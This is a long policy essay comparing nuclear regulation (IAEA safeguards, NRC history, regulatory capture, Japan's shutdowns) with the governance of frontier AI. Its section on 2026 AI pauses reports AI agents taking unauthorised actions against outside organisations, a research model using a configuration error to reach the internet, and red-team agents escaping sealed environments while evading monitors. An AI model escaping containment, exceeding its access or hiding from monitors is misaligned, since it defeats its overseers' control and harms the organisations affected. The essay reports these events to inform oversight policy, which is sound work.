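| Dearer electricity, 21 Japanese cities | 1,280 | 2011–2014 |
| Dearer electricity, all of Japan | More than 4,500 | 2011–2014 |
| Air pollution from Germany's closures | 1,100 a year | 2019 working paper |

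The first four figures come from Neidell and colleagues, who took the radiation projection and the evacuation count from other sources. Ritchie's higher figure of 2,300 comes from a later count.

Despite the figures in the table, Japan may still have been right to stop its reactors in the spring of 2011. Nobody knew then how many other plants had the same weakness, and the accident could have been much worse if the wind had carried more of the radioactive material towards Tokyo. The case for keeping nearly the whole fleet closed for years is much weaker. Japanese reactors had run for about 1,500 reactor-years before the accident. If they had one such accident every 1,500 reactor-years, 54 reactors would have a 3.6 per cent chance of one each year. Multiplying that by TEPCO's expected bill of ¥13.8 trillion gives an average loss of about ¥0.5 trillion a year, compared with the roughly ¥3.1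 trillion a year it cost to replace the nuclear power.

Japan could have restarted the plants least exposed to tsunamis first, while improving the others. But that would have required a regulator the public trusted, and Japan had to set up a new one.

### The AI pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work three times between July and September 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters for work in which they could execute code. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes this pause to the attack and to early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

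OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer to assess how its models behaved, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It started the run on 28 August.

The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped from sealed environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and resumed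 training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

Anthropic also paused some work. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

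The companies decided what to stop and when to restart. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards that METR and Redwood Research had found, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. As of December 2026, no American law required anyone outside a company to approve such a restart. A Japanese utility needs the regulator's approval, and usually the governor's consent, to restart a reactor.

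The companies' restart conditions were also vague. A requirement for "more evidence" does not specify how much evidence is enough or what result would keep the training run on hold. A company under pressure to catch up with its rivals can therefore decide that almost any result is good enough.

Biology provides a better precedent for pausing research. David Victor, the political scientist who wants an AI version of INPO, told KPBS that the lessons from nuclear power are mostly about operating a technology safely, while AI, like genetic engineering, also carries risks when it is being invented. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. The next year, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the experiments could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the danger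 of each one. The American government issued guidelines in 1976. An AI regulator could likewise publish the security required for each level of ability before companies reached it, and have someone independent check their security.

### Reporting accidents and near misses

All three reactor accidents had forerunners. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency water, as operators at Three Mile Island later did. The Davis-Besse reactor was at low power, and the operators found the problem in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that the same mistake could be much worse elsewhere, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island's operators.

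Tests in Lithuania in 1983 revealed the dangerous effect of the control rods used at Chernobyl, but the designers did not correct it in time. In 2008, TEPCO engineers calculated that a tsunami at Fukushima could reach 15.7 metres, although a court later held that the estimate was not solid enough to make executives liable.

American nuclear operators must now telephone the NRC within one, four or eight hours of a significant event, depending on how urgent it is. They must usually also send a written report within 60 days, and the NRC publishes most of these reports. Operators have to report near misses too, such as a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working. INPO also shares lessons privately with its members.

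AI developers get more time to report than nuclear operators, usually 15 days in California and 72 hours under New York's upcoming law, and they have to report less. California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. If nobody is hurt, a loss of control counts only if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A rule this narrow would not have covered the 1977 fault at Davis-Besse. California also keeps the reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymous summaries.

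Developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI later reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. It deserves credit for that review, but outsiders can't tell how many cases it missed. Similarly, after the Chernobyl accident, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation before the Soviet government admitted what had happened. Within five months, governments had negotiated a treaty requiring prompt warning of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. There is no equivalent treaty for AI.

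Victor points to aviation, where people report their own failures as well as one another's. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American pilots, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. AI companies may need similar protection when they report near misses, since their reports could otherwise help competitors or people suing them. The protection should not cover deliberate violations or concealment.

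### What a pause in training costs

People do not rely on an AI model that is still in development the way they rely on power plants for heating. OpenAI kept working on its customer-facing products during the August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so users kept the services they already had. OpenAI has described the wider security work as bringing "great cost and delays to frontier research". The public also waits longer for a better model, but an 11-day delay is very short compared with the years that Japan's reactors stood idle.

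Longer pauses would do more harm, especially if they bound only the careful companies and let others overtake them. A pause can also slow safety research. While Anthropic's outside hacking tests were on hold, for example, evaluators had one less way to learn what its models could do. A regulator should therefore stop the dangerous activity but let tests continue wherever they can be run safely.

Withdrawing a model that people already use is more like closing a power station. A clinic might rely on it to check diagnoses, or a bank to detect fraud. Japan's utilities had old fossil-fuel plants they could bring back into service, but a business that has built its software around one model may have no replacement ready. Withdrawing a model will cause more disruption as more organisations depend on AI, and officials may then hesitate to order it even when the danger is serious. They could reduce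 that problem by requiring hospitals, banks and other essential services to keep a fallback, much as grid operators keep spare generating capacity.

### Models that nobody can recall

Within hours, a company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but this does not undo what the model has already done. If the model has planted malicious software or stolen passwords, somebody still has to find the software and change the passwords.

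Once a model's weights are public, the company can't stop new people from using it. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not delete those that people had already downloaded, and pausing its training would not have affected them.

Governments could still ask hosting sites to remove the model's files and cloud companies to refuse to run it, which would slow people who lack the expensive chips that the largest models need. They could also protect likely targets by repairing vulnerable software or tightening checks on orders for dangerous DNA. These measures would delay misuse, but determined users can run a stolen or downloaded model in private, and cheaper chips will make that easier.

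A developer could reduce the danger by offering a new model only through its own service at first, and publishing the weights after several months without a serious incident. During that time it could still correct or withdraw the model. The trial would not reveal every misuse, because criminals can remove safeguards from downloaded weights but not from the online service. Testers would have to try the model with its safeguards removed before the developer published the weights.

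## How is peaceful use kept apart from weapons use?

The IAEA estimates that a country with pure plutonium oxide and a workshop ready could make the metal parts of a bomb in one to three weeks. That leaves little time to negotiate or impose sanctions. International inspectors therefore try to detect quickly when a government takes material from its civilian plants, and hope that the risk of discovery will deter it.

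### Why the same plants can serve reactors and bombs

A power reactor alone doesn't give a country a bomb. Its fresh fuel contains too little uranium-235, and the plutonium in its spent fuel is mixed with intensely radioactive waste. But the plants that enrich uranium for fuel can also enrich it enough for a bomb, and the plants that reprocess spent fuel can separate out the plutonium.

About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. To make reactor fuel at 4 per cent, an enrichment plant has to remove about 825 of the other 993. To make bomb material at 90 per cent, it has to remove only about 167 more. A plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore done most of the enrichment needed for bomb material.

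A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid and separates it into about 96 per cent uranium, 1 per cent plutonium and 3 per cent waste, according to Nuclear Monitor's *The plutonium problem*. The owner can put the plutonium into new reactor fuel or into a weapon.

### Technology in return for inspection

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology through an international agency. The United States and the Soviet Union later supplied research reactors to dozens of countries. At first the IAEA inspected only particular plants and materials, usually because the supplier had made inspection a condition of the sale.

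The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, turned this into a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

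The Non-Proliferation Treaty treats its members unequally. In the five countries it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA inspects only selected facilities, and governments can withdraw material from inspection, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Any member can also leave the treaty on three months' notice.

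### How inspectors keep track of the material

Safeguards are the accounting and inspection meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The government first declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and how each plant is designed. Operators then record all the material that enters or leaves, and regularly measure what is there.

Inspectors compare these records with the government's reports and take their own measurements. They can't measure everything, so they choose items at random. If five of 100 containers are fakes, inspectors who check 37 have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one.

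Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. If the seal on a container is intact, they usually don't have to measure the contents again. Governments normally get at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere, but some inspections come without warning.

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to at least 20 per cent). Inspectors need to check some forms of material more often because they could be turned into bomb parts sooner. Plutonium metal would take seven to ten days, and plutonium in spent fuel would take one to three months.

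### How a measurement error can hide a bomb

Fuel rods are easy to count, but a reprocessing plant handles plutonium as a liquid and a powder. Some of it sticks to pipes or ends up in waste, so the plant's records never exactly match what the operator measures. The difference is called "material unaccounted for".

Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed to recover up to 8 tons of plutonium a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). Utilities hoped to open it in 2006, but its owner has postponed the opening more than 25 times. The table uses invented figures to show a year at a plant of that size.

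| Item | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| In the plant at the start | 500 |
| Arrives in spent fuel | + 8,000 |
| Leaves as product and waste | − 7,900 |
| Should remain | 600 |
| Measured at the end | 560 |
| Unaccounted for | 40 |

The missing 40 kilograms would be five significant quantities. But Wisconsin Project's *Testimony*, from an earlier debate over nuclear trade with Japan, put the measurement uncertainty at 1 per cent at best. That is at least 80 kilograms in 8,000, so a gap of 40 kilograms could be measurement error.

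If inspectors investigated every gap, they would constantly accuse honest operators. Suppose they accept one false alarm in 100 years of honest operation. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kilograms, inspectors can raise the alarm only when more than about 186 kilograms are missing. Stealing 8 kilograms would then raise the chance of an alarm from 1 per cent to just 1.3 per cent.

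The same test works much better at a small plant. The German plant at Karlsruhe, which closed in 1990, produced about 300 kilograms of plutonium a year. One per cent of that is 3 kilograms, and the theft of 8 kilograms would have set off the alarm about 63 per cent of the time.

CNIC's *Data* points out that gaps can also add up over several years. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its older plant at Tokai was 206 kilograms short after 25 years of operation. Officials later explained all but 59 kilograms, which is still more than seven significant quantities.

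Inspectors monitor a plant's operations as well as its accounts. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes how inspectors at Karlsruhe were on duty or on call around the clock and tracked 25 tanks from the plant's own chart recorders. A thief would have had to falsify several charts consistently. Balancing the books more often helps to catch a sudden theft, but a slow one is harder to detect. An older study for the NRC found that inspectors would miss their detection goals for slow theft at a plant making 1,500 kilograms a year, unless its designers added features to help them. Plants the size of Rokkasho would need still more of these features.

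### What inspectors missed in Iraq

A bigger weakness than measurement error is that inspectors can miss undeclared work, as they did in Iraq. Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors who visited its Tuwaitha nuclear centre about twice a year found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for years. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not visited.

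The rules were part of the reason inspectors missed this. On routine visits, they could go only to "strategic points" agreed with the government. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had little information about where to look. Iraq also started a crash programme in 1990 to extract bomb material from reactor fuel that was under safeguards, hoping to finish before inspectors noticed. Bombing stopped the work in January 1991.

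Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat 1991 as a dividing line in the history of safeguards. In 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme that led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which countries may choose to sign in addition to their ordinary safeguards agreement. A country that signs must declare much more, including its uranium mines and any manufacture of centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away.

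Under an ordinary agreement, the IAEA can usually conclude only that declared material has stayed in peaceful use. Where the protocol is in force, the extra access lets the agency also look for undeclared material, and it may conclude that there is no sign of any. Hiroshima for Peace reports that, for one year in the early 2020s, the IAEA reached that conclusion for 72 countries and was still evaluating 60 others that had the protocol.

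### The record since 1991

North Korea showed that detecting a violation doesn't necessarily stop a country from building a bomb. In 1992 inspectors found that plutonium samples did not match the country's declaration. North Korea refused a special inspection, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The current crisis is in Iran, which stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 but still allowed almost daily inspections until Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. One enrichment plant, at Isfahan, has never been inspected. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors were due the next day, when the attacks began.

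The IAEA last estimated Iran's stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade is done. Inspectors now don't know where the uranium is. In November 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, wrote that the IAEA was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors can't check whether Iran has diverted the uranium, and Grossi's statement is not evidence that it has.

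Iran argues that it need not accept full inspections while under threat of attack, and accuses the United States and Israel of using inspections as legal cover for their strikes. The IAEA cannot force Iran to admit inspectors. Its board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

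Still, nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than many expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. The NPT is part of the reason, along with American promises to defend allies and the cost of building a bomb.

### An IAEA and a treaty for AI

Several proposals would copy parts of this system for AI. Belfield suggests an International AI Agency with the IAEA's three main jobs: setting standards, checking that countries follow them, and spreading the benefits. It could begin by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, and later send auditors into data centres. He points out that the IAEA also started small and had no model agreement for inspecting all of a country's nuclear material until the early 1970s.

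A "Secure Chips Agreement", Belfield's counterpart to the NPT, would support the agency. The NPT forbids members to export nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would likewise refuse to sell large numbers of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), which Hatz summarises, takes its name from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. It proposes a group of countries that would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly restrict supplies to countries that stayed out.

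China is the obvious difficulty. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it. The NPT, by contrast, had Soviet support from the start. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), who argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Members of an agreement without China could slow Chinese developers by denying them chips, but they could not inspect those developers and so would have less reason to restrain themselves.

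### Is there a plutonium for AI?

A guest article in AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. It argues that AI has no such input. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have already taken many to China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Better algorithms also let developers do more with fewer or older chips. Export controls can therefore delay the technology's spread but can't stop it.

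Belfield replies that the chip supply is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods on the international list of controlled nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. Advanced chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stockpile them for long, whereas plutonium can still be used in a bomb after 50 years.

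Belfield's argument is stronger for the next few years, at least for the largest training runs. The AI Frontiers article is probably right about the longer term, because today's concentration reflects skill and investment, which rivals can eventually match. A government that relies on chip controls should therefore use the time they provide to reach agreements that don't depend on those controls.

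### Counting chips

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one way. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so an honest company's books should balance exactly, with no measurement error that could hide a theft. Belfield would start with a registry based on reports from six companies, followed by random audits. If a company had secretly passed on 1 per cent of its 100,000 chips, an auditor who looked for 300 chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

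Auditors might be able to check a chip's location without visiting, by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the sender. Another proposal uses similar questions to detect whether chips are being used for an unreported training run.

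But as Hatz notes, hidden chips are harder to find than hidden uranium because chips are not radioactive. It is also hard to say how many chips would be a significant quantity. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, might do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 32,000 of them for 90 days, or 8,000 for a year. If the computation needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, about 1,400 chips could reach the same performance in 90 days three years later. A chip limit would therefore need regular revision, whereas the IAEA can use the same 8-kilogram figure for plutonium for decades.

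### Training can be watched more easily than use

Safeguards suit the training of the largest models fairly well. Belfield expects that a single training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Such a site would be hard to hide, and only a few suppliers could equip it. However, inspectors would still have to find out what the site was doing. A swab can reveal whether a centrifuge plant has enriched uranium beyond its declared level, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

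Once training ends, the conditions that most help nuclear safeguards no longer hold. An inventory can reveal that plutonium was stolen, but not that a model's weights were copied, because the original stays in place. A thief also doesn't need weeks to make the copy usable.

Reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent can't explode like a bomb, and the IAEA can use 20 per cent as a legal line between low and high enrichment. AI models have no comparable measure. The same model may help one chemist design a medicine and another design a poison, without any change to its weights. Controls on use therefore have to look at who is asking and what they want, which raises privacy problems that uranium accounting never did.

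Sharing the benefits may be easier for AI than for nuclear power. The IAEA keeps a bank of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, so that a country whose supply fails has less reason to build its own enrichment plant. Developers could similarly give foreign hospitals and universities access to a model over the internet without handing over the weights. But governments that depend on this access may fear that the US government will cut it off, and they can already download capable open-weight models without accepting inspectors.

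## How do these regulators fail?

Inspections and licences protect the public only if the agency wants to find problems and can act on them. Nuclear regulators have sometimes sided with the industry, imposed rules that cost more than they saved, or changed course because a new government told them to.

### The agency that promoted and policed reactors

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the American nuclear programme from 1946. A 1954 law gave it three jobs: to keep making weapons, encourage companies to build reactors, and protect the public from those reactors.

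The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the two jobs conflicted. In 1964 the AEC asked scientists to update its 1957 study of the worst possible accident, which had estimated 3,400 deaths. Reactors had grown much bigger, and the new estimate was as high as 45,000. The AEC did not publish the update, and released the drafts only in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit.

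The AEC also overrode its own experts. In 1971 it issued interim rules for emergency cooling systems. At public hearings in 1972, engineers from its laboratories testified that the evidence behind the rules was weak. At the end of 1973, the AEC lowered the maximum temperature allowed for fuel tubes from 2,300°F to 2,200°F, which is still the limit. Also in 1973, Alvin Weinberg, who had called for nuclear regulation in 1945, lost his job as head of the Oak Ridge laboratory. He later wrote that a powerful congressman had told him to consider leaving nuclear energy if he was worried about reactor safety.

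By then both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to split the agency. President Ford signed the law that split it on 11 October 1974, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history by the official historians of the two successor bodies. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975. Research and promotion went to another new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

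Some supporters of nuclear power regret the split. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, notes that many observers see it as a turning point because it broke up a single focused agency that had handled research, development and regulation. An agency that only regulates gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity, so it may become too cautious. But the split can't explain most of the industry's troubles, since reactor costs had been rising for years before 1974.

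### Capture in Japan

Until 2012, Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulating and promoting the industry, and some retired to well-paid posts at the utilities. In 2000 an inspector who had worked for General Electric told the government that TEPCO had falsified safety records. Officials passed his name to TEPCO, and the public heard nothing about the case for two years.

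In July 2012, a parliamentary inquiry into the Fukushima accident called it "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The inquiry found that in the early 1990s a government safety panel had asked utilities to help write the reasons they need not prepare for a long power failure. By 2006 both the regulator and TEPCO knew that a large tsunami could cut off all power at the plant, but the regulator did not order TEPCO to fix the problem.

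The inquiry's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed a Japanese habit of obedience. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that blaming the culture excuses the people who made the decisions. The survival of the Onagawa plant supports his objection. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake and had the same regulator, but its owner had built it nearly 15 metres above the sea, and it survived a wave of about 13 metres. So TEPCO could have dealt with the danger too, but because the regulator was weak, nobody outside the company made it do so.

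### Why American reactors became so expensive

A regulator can also do harm by being too strict, if its rules make a safe source of electricity so expensive that people burn coal instead. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) compared the cost of building reactors in several countries, excluding interest. American reactors started around 1967 cost less than $1,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Most American reactors still unfinished at the time of the Three Mile Island accident cost $3,000 to $6,000 per kilowatt, and a few cost far more.

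Safety rules caused part of the increase in reactor costs. Charles Komanoff (1981), a consultant and critic of nuclear power, found that the real cost of new reactors rose by 142 per cent between 1971 and 1978, and attributed most of the rise to tighter safety requirements. He thought regulators were right to demand more of each reactor as the number of reactors grew. The cost of coal plants rose by 68 per cent over the same years, partly because of new pollution rules.

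Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) put more weight on how companies built the plants. More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. At recent plants, labour productivity was as little as a thirteenth of what the industry expected.

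Management mattered, because plants under the same regulator had very different costs. Florida Power & Light finished its St. Lucie 2 reactor in 1983 after six years, for about $1.4 billion. The smaller Shoreham reactor in New York took more than a decade and cost over $5 billion, and local opposition kept it from opening commercially.

But it is hard to separate the effects of regulation from those of management. If the NRC changes a rule about pipe supports halfway through construction, workers stand idle while engineers redraw the plans. A researcher may then record the lost time as low productivity, even though the rule change caused it.

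France and South Korea kept costs down better than the United States. France's national utility built 58 reactors in a few standard series with one main supplier, while dozens of American utilities ordered different designs from several manufacturers. According to the French state auditors, the cost per kilowatt still roughly doubled between France's first large reactors and some of its last. Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel (2015) studied France and the United States and found that experience lowered costs when the same firm built the same model again.

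Lovering and colleagues found that South Korean reactor construction costs fell by about half between 1971 and 2008. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues (2017) replied that the Korean figures came from the industry and had not been independently audited. Some of the savings may also have made the reactors less safe. In 2012 and 2013, investigators found that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of parts, and several reactors had to shut down.

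Standard designs don't help much once the builders have lost their skills. France's newest reactor, at Flamanville, started up 12 years late, and its estimated cost had risen from €3.3 billion to about €13 billion.

### Devanney's case against the NRC

Jack Devanney, an engineer who has worked on a molten-salt reactor design, makes the best-known case against the NRC in his book *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020). He argues that officials are punished for approving a plant that leaks but not for blocking one that would have replaced coal. He also objects to the ALARA rule on radiation doses, arguing that whenever engineers make reactors cheaper, regulators can decide that the owners can afford more protection, so nuclear power never becomes cheaper than its rivals.

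Devanney proposes dropping the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk, automatically compensating people exposed to radiation by a plant, and letting insurers rather than the NRC decide what makes a plant safe enough.

His argument about ALARA is weak. France and South Korea also apply ALARA, and they built reactors much more cheaply. The NRC expects dropping it to save the industry less than $10 million a year, which is tiny compared with the cost of a reactor. His insurers would also have too few accidents to set a price, as insurers did in 1957.

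His point about incentives is much stronger. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If coal plants supplied that electricity instead, and killed 22 people per terawatt-hour as American ones did around 2000, about 175 people would die each year. A rule that delayed the reactor by a year would have to save at least that many lives to be worthwhile on health grounds. The figure would drop to about 22 if gas replaced the reactor, and almost to zero if wind did. But the NRC's safety goals don't require the agency to count the people who die when a reactor is not built.

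### The order to remake the NRC

In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump accused the NRC of protecting Americans from "the most remote risks" while ignoring the pollution from other power plants. He pointed out that companies had completed 133 of the reactors the country authorised between 1954 and 1978, but that only two of those authorised since had entered commercial operation.

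That comparison puts too much blame on the NRC, because for decades hardly any company applied to build a reactor. The agency expected at least 20 applications in 2007 and hired staff to handle them, but most of the projects fizzled, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026). Cheap gas had made new reactors hard to justify.

The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an old one can keep running. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so the order enforces these deadlines by capping the fees. The NRC may pause a deadline only if the applicant causes the delay.

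It also told the NRC to rewrite its regulations by November 2026, working with the White House budget office and a team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting programme. In a September letter (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur counted 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under revision. They asked whether anyone had studied the changes' combined effect on safety, and what evidence would make the NRC restore a rule it had dropped.

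The order partly reverses the 1974 split. It makes "facilitating nuclear power" part of the NRC's mission and directs the agency to consider nuclear power's economic and military benefits alongside safety. A president can't change the Atomic Energy Act, which still requires adequate protection however useful a plant is. But officials decide what counts as adequate, and they now have instructions to consider the benefits.

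Congress had already pushed in this direction in the 2024 ADVANCE Act, where it told the NRC not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. In *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget*, Republican senator Capito (2026) described a bipartisan effort to make the agency work "smarter, faster and cheaper". She also warned that the NRC could create uncertainty for companies if it did not make the changes carefully.

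### Independence and staff

Five commissioners run the NRC. They serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party, so that no president can quickly replace them all. On the day Trump signed the order, the White House said it would not remove or replace any of them, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. Three weeks later, Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause.

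The agency has also lost experienced people. *Nuclear Power* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. The ADVANCE Act had allowed the NRC to hire people directly and pay them more, but by July 2026 the agency had used neither power and had only given 18 people a total of $335,000 in bonuses.

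Freedom Bunker, which defends the changes, uses the same audit to show that the NRC dismissed only four people and that most of those interviewed were not worried about the agency's ability to ensure safety. It adds that the NRC approved construction of a new type of small reactor in 14 months, though it had once expected such a review to take 36.

Commissioner Bradley Crowell is less confident. He told senators that "interns and fellows" would replace the most experienced staff (FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*). He also said that the NRC had met its fast schedules while handling roughly one application at a time, and might struggle with several different designs at once (EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners* (2026)). The White House also wants to cut the budget of the NRC's inspector general, whose office criticised the NRC for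 sparing the owner of Davis-Besse expense, by 24 per cent.

### AI's electricity as a reason to hurry

The order's opening paragraph names AI among the industries that nuclear power could supply. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told senators in May 2026 that the country "urgently needs more energy" because of AI data centres and industrial growth.

In a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the government is using a supposed AI arms race to discard safety standards. They object to deadlines that apply whether or not a reactor design has a safety record, and to giving the budget office and the Departments of Energy and Defense more influence over a regulator that Congress made independent. They also warn of conflicts of interest when AI companies invest in the firms that will supply their power. Sam Altman, who suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, chaired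 the reactor company Oklo until April 2025.

Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that hurrying nuclear licensing will achieve its purpose. AI companies have asked for 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, but nuclear projects often take 10 to 20 years. Saving 22 months on a licence helps, but most of that time remains. This is a good argument against speeding up licensing for the sake of the AI race, though faster licensing could still be worthwhile for replacing coal in the 2030s.

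Nieh denies that the NRC has given up its independence. "Independence does not mean isolation," he said in June (Acharya, *Independence does not mean isolation*, 2026). He also promised senators no "rubber-stamping". POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) lists results that he credits to the order, including the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades and 18 licence renewals. The NRC has also kept the linear no-threshold model despite the order's criticism of it.

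But fast approvals don't show whether the reviews were careful, and the accident record won't either for a long time. The United States has 94 working reactors. If their average core damage frequency doubled from 1 in 20,000 a year to 1 in 10,000, the expected wait for an accident would fall from about 210 years to about 105. No president would be in office long enough to notice. Inspections could reveal a decline much sooner, but NRC staff have proposed fewer of them. In Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency* (2026), former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane cites Fukushima as a warning about political influence on a regulator.

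When one president pushes the NRC to change its rules, the next can push the other way. Building a reactor takes longer than a president's term, so companies that invest under one set of rules may have to operate under another. Owners of coal plants have had the same problem with carbon limits. Elected governments are still entitled to change the rules, and Devanney's supporters would say that the NRC needed outside pressure.

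### The bodies that test AI models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and made it the industry's main contact in government. He asked it to test models for dangers to national security, but also to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. CAISI therefore has a conflict of interest much like that of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

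The UK AI Security Institute is part of the ministry that promotes the British technology industry. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and, in the same statement, announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The institute has more money and technical staff than most similar bodies, but Parliament has given it no legal power over developers.

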